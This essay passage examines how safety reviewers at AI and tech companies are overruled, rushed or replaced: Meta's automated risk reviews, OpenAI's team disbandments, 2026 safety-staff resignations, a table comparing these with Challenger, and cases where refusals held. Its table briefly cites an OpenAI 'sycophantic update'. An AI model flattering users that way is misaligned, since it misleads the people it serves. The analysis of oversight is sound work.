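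In 2025 Meta took away a veto held by human reviewers without overruling any of them. That May, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that the company planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of how new features might harm users' privacy or society. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change before it went out. Under the new system, a product team fills in a questionnaire, usually gets an instant decision with a list of requirements, and confirms for itself that it has met them.

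Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and keeping human experts for new or complex ones. According to NPR, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. That October, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organization as automated checks replaced manual ones.

An automatic check can cover every feature, while human reviewers with thousands of trivial changes to approve will probably stop reading them. But the people answering its questions want to launch. The loan officers that Berg and Puri studied re-entered data until their applications passed, and a product manager can similarly learn quickly which answers get instant approval. Before the change, a human reviewer who found the answers suspicious could have held the feature back.

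OpenAI has reorganized its safety staff several times. In 2024 it disbanded its Superalignment team, which worked on extreme risks from future AI. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned days after the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That October, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was also disbanding its AGI Readiness team and moving its staff to other teams. Safety specialists may learn more by working closer to the products, but they may also find it harder to object because their new managers have products to ship.

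### The 2026 resignations

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Public attention to AI risk then surged, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (October 2026).

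Robinson's complaint deserves attention because someone who compiles safety reports sees both the evidence and the pressure to finish. OpenAI's reply also has some support, because the company had paused training runs that August. But "broken" describes a culture, and Coxon's warning covers two whole companies, so outsiders can't check either criticism the way they can check the Challenger testimony. In that case, investigators could ask who had recommended what, and when.

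In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 8, 2026), the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged others to follow. The case for leaving is good if staff have no real influence, because their presence then mostly makes the company look more careful than it is. But someone who has left can't object to the next launch, and their replacement may be less inclined to. Leaving also works only once. The possibility of leaving can be more powerful, especially when several people who are hard to replace might go together.

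Some people stay and speak publicly. That September, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally estimated the risk of extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he judged current models low-risk. An employee can do this comfortably only if the employer is unusually tolerant or the employee is unusually valuable.

### How the objections failed

| | Who could object | What they could formally do | What defeated them | What the decision-makers reply |
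|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Thiokol's engineers | Advise managers who could withhold approval | They had to prove the launch was unsafe | The data were inconclusive |
| GPT-4 in India | The joint safety board | Review a model before release | Microsoft began without it | The board approved the tests later |
| GPT-4o | OpenAI's safety testers | Report results to the company's advisers and leaders | They had one week | A week was enough |
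| Sycophantic update | OpenAI's expert testers | Report their impressions | Favorable test results counted for more | It was the wrong call |
| Meta's reviews | Human risk reviewers | Hold back a feature | Automated decisions replaced most reviews | Only low-risk decisions are automatic |

These cases call for different remedies. A company can settle the burden of proof in advance by writing down what evidence a launch needs and delaying the launch if any is missing. But such a rule wouldn't have helped the joint safety board, because Microsoft didn't ask for the board's approval. The board would have needed practical control, such as holding the credentials for running the model on live users until it had approved.

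Shortened reviews are harder to prevent, because every launch has a date. A company could guarantee reviewers a minimum number of days, counted from when they receive the final version, and postpone the launch if that version arrives late. Time pressure can also combine with other weaknesses. In the London Whale case, JPMorgan's reviewers were rushed and also failed to enforce a condition they had set themselves.

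No internal rule gives much protection against replacing the reviewers, because a company's leaders are entitled to reorganize it. This may also be the hardest way to overrule them for outsiders to notice. A reviewer whose job no longer exists never hears about the feature they would have refused, so they can't testify about it as Thiokol's engineers could about the argument they had lost. Surveys on pressure to approve AI also miss such cases, because they can only count people who are still asked for approval.

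### Refusals that held

Some objections do succeed. In August 2025 Microsoft offered xAI's Grok 4 on its Azure cloud service only as a limited preview. *Microsoft Slows Rollout of Elon Musk's Grok 4 AI Model* (Harikrishnan, 2025) attributes this to safety concerns after earlier controversies, and contrasts it with how quickly Microsoft had added other new models that year. Microsoft also had a large stake in OpenAI, a competitor of xAI, so it may have found caution easier than usual.

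OpenAI has delayed or withheld some of its products over safety concerns. In 2019 it delayed the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for almost nine months because it feared misuse. Many researchers thought this excessive, and the release caused no obvious disaster. It withheld some of GPT-4o's multimedia features at launch to continue safety work, even though it rushed the other tests. In July 2025 Altman postponed the release of a downloadable model, which came out in August. He said that it needed more safety tests and that OpenAI couldn't take it back once it was out.

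Most of these were delays or restrictions rather than cancellations, and a delay is probably the kind of refusal that companies accept most easily. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced the delay there himself. It isn't public whether a safety team had demanded it or whether he would have listened if he had disagreed, so the case doesn't show that OpenAI's safety staff can force a delay.

The joint safety board may also have refused approval for some GPT-4 enhancements. If Toner was right that it had approved only one of the three, it had either rejected the other two or not yet approved them. This became known only because a director found that Altman had claimed otherwise.

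Successful refusals usually leave less evidence than overruled ones. The company has no product to announce or accident to explain, the person who objected has no grievance to take to a journalist, and colleagues may have signed confidentiality agreements. Often nobody formally refuses, because a manager who hears that the safety team is unhappy withdraws or changes the proposal before the meeting.

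The public record can be badly distorted if overridden objections are more likely to become public than respected ones. Suppose safety staff object to 100 launches, and companies respect 90 of the objections and override ten. If half of the overridden objections become public but only 2% of the others do, outsiders will hear of five overridden objections and about two respected ones. They will conclude that companies usually override safety staff, even though companies respected 90% of the objections. In reality, companies could just as easily override 90% and respect 10%.

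Even a well-documented refusal can't show what would have happened without it. Nobody knows whether the extra month of testing prevented any harm from the model Altman postponed, and the manager whose launch was delayed may reasonably suspect that it didn't.

The decision to postpone Challenger's launch because of crosswinds on January 27, 1986, is a rare example with a full record. NASA had a crosswind limit, anyone could read the measurement, and the managers who could stop the launch were in the discussion. They called it off at 12:36 p.m., and nobody had to prove that the shuttle would crash. NASA had no equivalent limit for the temperature of the joints. The decision appears in the Rogers Commission's chronology only because Challenger was destroyed the next day.
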